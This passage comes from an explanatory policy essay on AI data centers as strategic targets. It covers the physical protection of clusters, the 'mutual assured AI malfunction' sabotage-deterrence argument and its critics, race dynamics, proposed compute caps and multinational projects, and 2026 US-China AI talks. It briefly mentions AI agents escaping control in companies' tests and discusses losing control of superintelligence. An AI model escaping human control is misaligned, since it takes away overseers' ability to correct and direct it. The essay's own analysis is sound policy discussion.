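Owners can protect sites by strengthening buildings, putting halls underground, jamming drones' radio links and installing air defences. Brookings cautions that these measures are expensive and may not stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply. If they added 5 per cent to the cost of a gigawatt site, or $1.9 billion, an owner would earn that back in about a month at Carnegie's rental price. The spending therefore makes sense for any owner who expects to lose more than a month's rent over the site's life. A government might want more protection,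 because its losses would go beyond the rent.

A developer can cheaply store copies of a model's parameters in several places and carry on elsewhere after an attack, because a model the size of Kimi K2.6 takes up only 500 gigabytes. But each copy gives thieves another chance to steal the model. Spare electrical transformers would also help a cluster recover, since new ones can take years to arrive.

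### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, think the vulnerability of clusters could keep the peace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. Their argument runs as follows:

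1. A state that raced far ahead might build an AI that let it disarm its rivals, or might lose control of an AI that endangered everyone.
2. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they wouldn't wait for it.
3. They could spy on the project, interfere with its training run by cyberattack and, in the extreme, attack the site.
4. Each state knows this, so none makes an open bid for dominance.

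"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, opposes a Manhattan Project for AI of the kind that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended. Such a project would be too large to hide, and they think it would invite the sabotage it was meant to avoid. To keep any conflict limited, they suggest that governments tell one another their red lines and build the largest data centers away from cities.

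The threat of attack deters a state only if it expects a rival to notice its project, dare to attack and succeed. Critics have doubts about all three. If the state puts these chances at 70, 50 and 60 per cent, it faces a 21 per cent risk of being stopped. A government that believed superintelligence would bring lasting dominance might accept that risk.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states can't see one another's progress clearly enough. Satellite images show cooling towers but not better training methods, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised many people who were watching China's chips. A state could miss a real breakthrough or attack a project that was nowhere near one. Hendrycks and his co-authors have a partial answer, which is that a cautious government might hold back because it can't be sure what a rival has noticed.

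In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr question the nuclear analogy and worry about escalation. Nuclear retaliation responds to an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage would be pre-emptive and based on a guess about where a research programme was heading. The threshold for sabotage is blurred because a lead in AI grows month by month and companies build the same clusters to sell chatbots. A missile strike on a data center in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the home territory of a nuclear power. Iran's strikes are weak evidence that anyone would do this in peacetime, because Iran was already under attack and hit sites in other countries.

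Dispersal makes sabotage less likely to succeed. Epoch AI gives the example of a training run spread over 23 sites. If an attacker disabled five on the first day and the rest could carry on, a 100-day run would take about 128 days. Disabling 12 would stretch it to about 209. The attacker would have to hit many places at once to gain a few months, and the victim would know it was at war. A pooled project on one site would be much easier to stop, so a government that took the threat of sabotage seriously would spread its chips out, which would weaken the threat.

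Deterrence by sabotage is therefore most believable when the sabotage is covert and limited. States already spy on one another's technology companies, and a cyberattack that ruins a few weeks of training might never become public. But such attacks probably wouldn't deter a rival, because a threat that nobody sees can't persuade anyone to stop.

### The case against the label

Ding and Dafoe note that the label "strategic" brings money and political attention, so industries have a reason to seek it. A data center company whose project is considered vital to defence can hope for faster permits and first place in the queue for turbines. From 1989 to 1992, the Pentagon listed twenty technologies as critical to American weapons. Ding and Dafoe judge that American efforts to pick strategic assets during the rivalry with Japan repeatedly went wrong.

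Calling something strategic can also alarm a rival. In 2015 China published Made in China 2025, a plan for ten industries that it called strategic. The US Trade Representative's 2018 report making the case for a trade war mentioned the plan 116 times. Each government could describe its own programme as catching up or keeping pace, while the other saw it as a threat. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes safety work and cooperation look like weakness.

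In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that if superintelligence would be as decisive as supporters of a race believe, then racing for it raises the risk of war and of losing control of the AI, and a government that won would hold more power than a democracy can safely contain. They think the two sides face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by racing whatever the other does.

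Suppose, using invented scores, that a country gets 4 points if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other side races. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the other side also holds back is above two thirds, so anything that lets each side check on the other can change the decision. If racing alone were worth 5 points, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did. The argument therefore depends on leaders believing that winning alone would be dangerous for them too.

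Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the opposing case. They fear that authoritarian governments would use AI for surveillance and to reduce their need for workers who might demand rights. Such governments also tend to hide failures, as the Soviet Union did at Chernobyl, which makes accidents with powerful AI more likely. They say that democracies need a larger share of the world's clusters, but that the buildout as a whole doesn't need to go faster. But from outside, China can't tell an effort to raise the democracies' share from an effort to speed up the whole buildout, and if each side tries to raise its share, the total grows faster anyway. Their worry about unchecked power also applies, in a milder form, to a democratic government that took over its companies' chips.

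### Limits and joint projects

Those who want to slow the race have proposed capping the largest training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban runs above 1e24 FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Governments would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents, which is two ordinary servers. A cap at that level would stop frontier development everywhere, but it would have to fall as training methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, a run at the limit would be worth 2.7e25 of today's FLOP after three years, slightly more than GPT-4's total. The plan therefore also restricts some research.

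Inspectors would easily find gigawatt sites but struggle to find small ones. Even Epoch AI's database covers only about half of the world's AI compute. Tracking chips from the factory would work better while a few companies make nearly all of them, but it would become harder as Huawei's output grows.

Countries could also build the largest cluster together. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single international institution with the sole right to develop advanced AI, while its member countries ban such work everywhere else. In Ding and Dafoe's terms, sharing the results would push the nationalization factor towards zero, as with ITER, and the cluster would stop being a strategic asset. But ITER's members don't expect fusion research to give any of them a military advantage soon, so they have less reason to cheat than members of an AI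 consortium would.

The closest precedent for international control failed. In 1946 the United States offered to place dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but it would have kept its own bombs until inspections were in place. The Soviet Union refused and built its own. The United States has about 72 per cent of the AI chips delivered since 2022, so if it made a similar offer now, it would again be asking others to trust the leader. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a more modest arrangement among democracies, with joint safety research, shared standards for reporting incidents and faster approval of one another's investments. This would be easier to agree on, but it leaves out China.

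### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials are talking about AI more than they did two years ago, but not about cluster size. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little followed. In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to open a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

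Chinese and US officials first discussed AI during trade talks in September, China's commerce ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later, at the White House, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, and the White House promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

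The alert channel exists mostly on paper. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that officials hadn't said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The article also described the dialogue as upcoming, and it isn't clear that a formal round has taken place since. Such a channel would cover events like the loss of control over AI agents in American companies' tests this summer, but each government would have to decide whether to admit a failure to its main rival.

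Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. In China's account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI must always remain under human control.

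TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation, how much a human has to do or how anyone would check. If the standard only requires a human to take part, it would have allowed the strike on the school in Minab, which people approved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments spell out which decisions humans must make. He wants both sides to work through concrete cases in which an AI error could start or widen a war.

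The talks' agenda does not include a cap on clusters. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Bessent says that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Calls for limits come from outside the talks. Wang, who co-wrote the sabotage argument, published an essay on 22 November warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

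Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs will probably take up much of their time, because their countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
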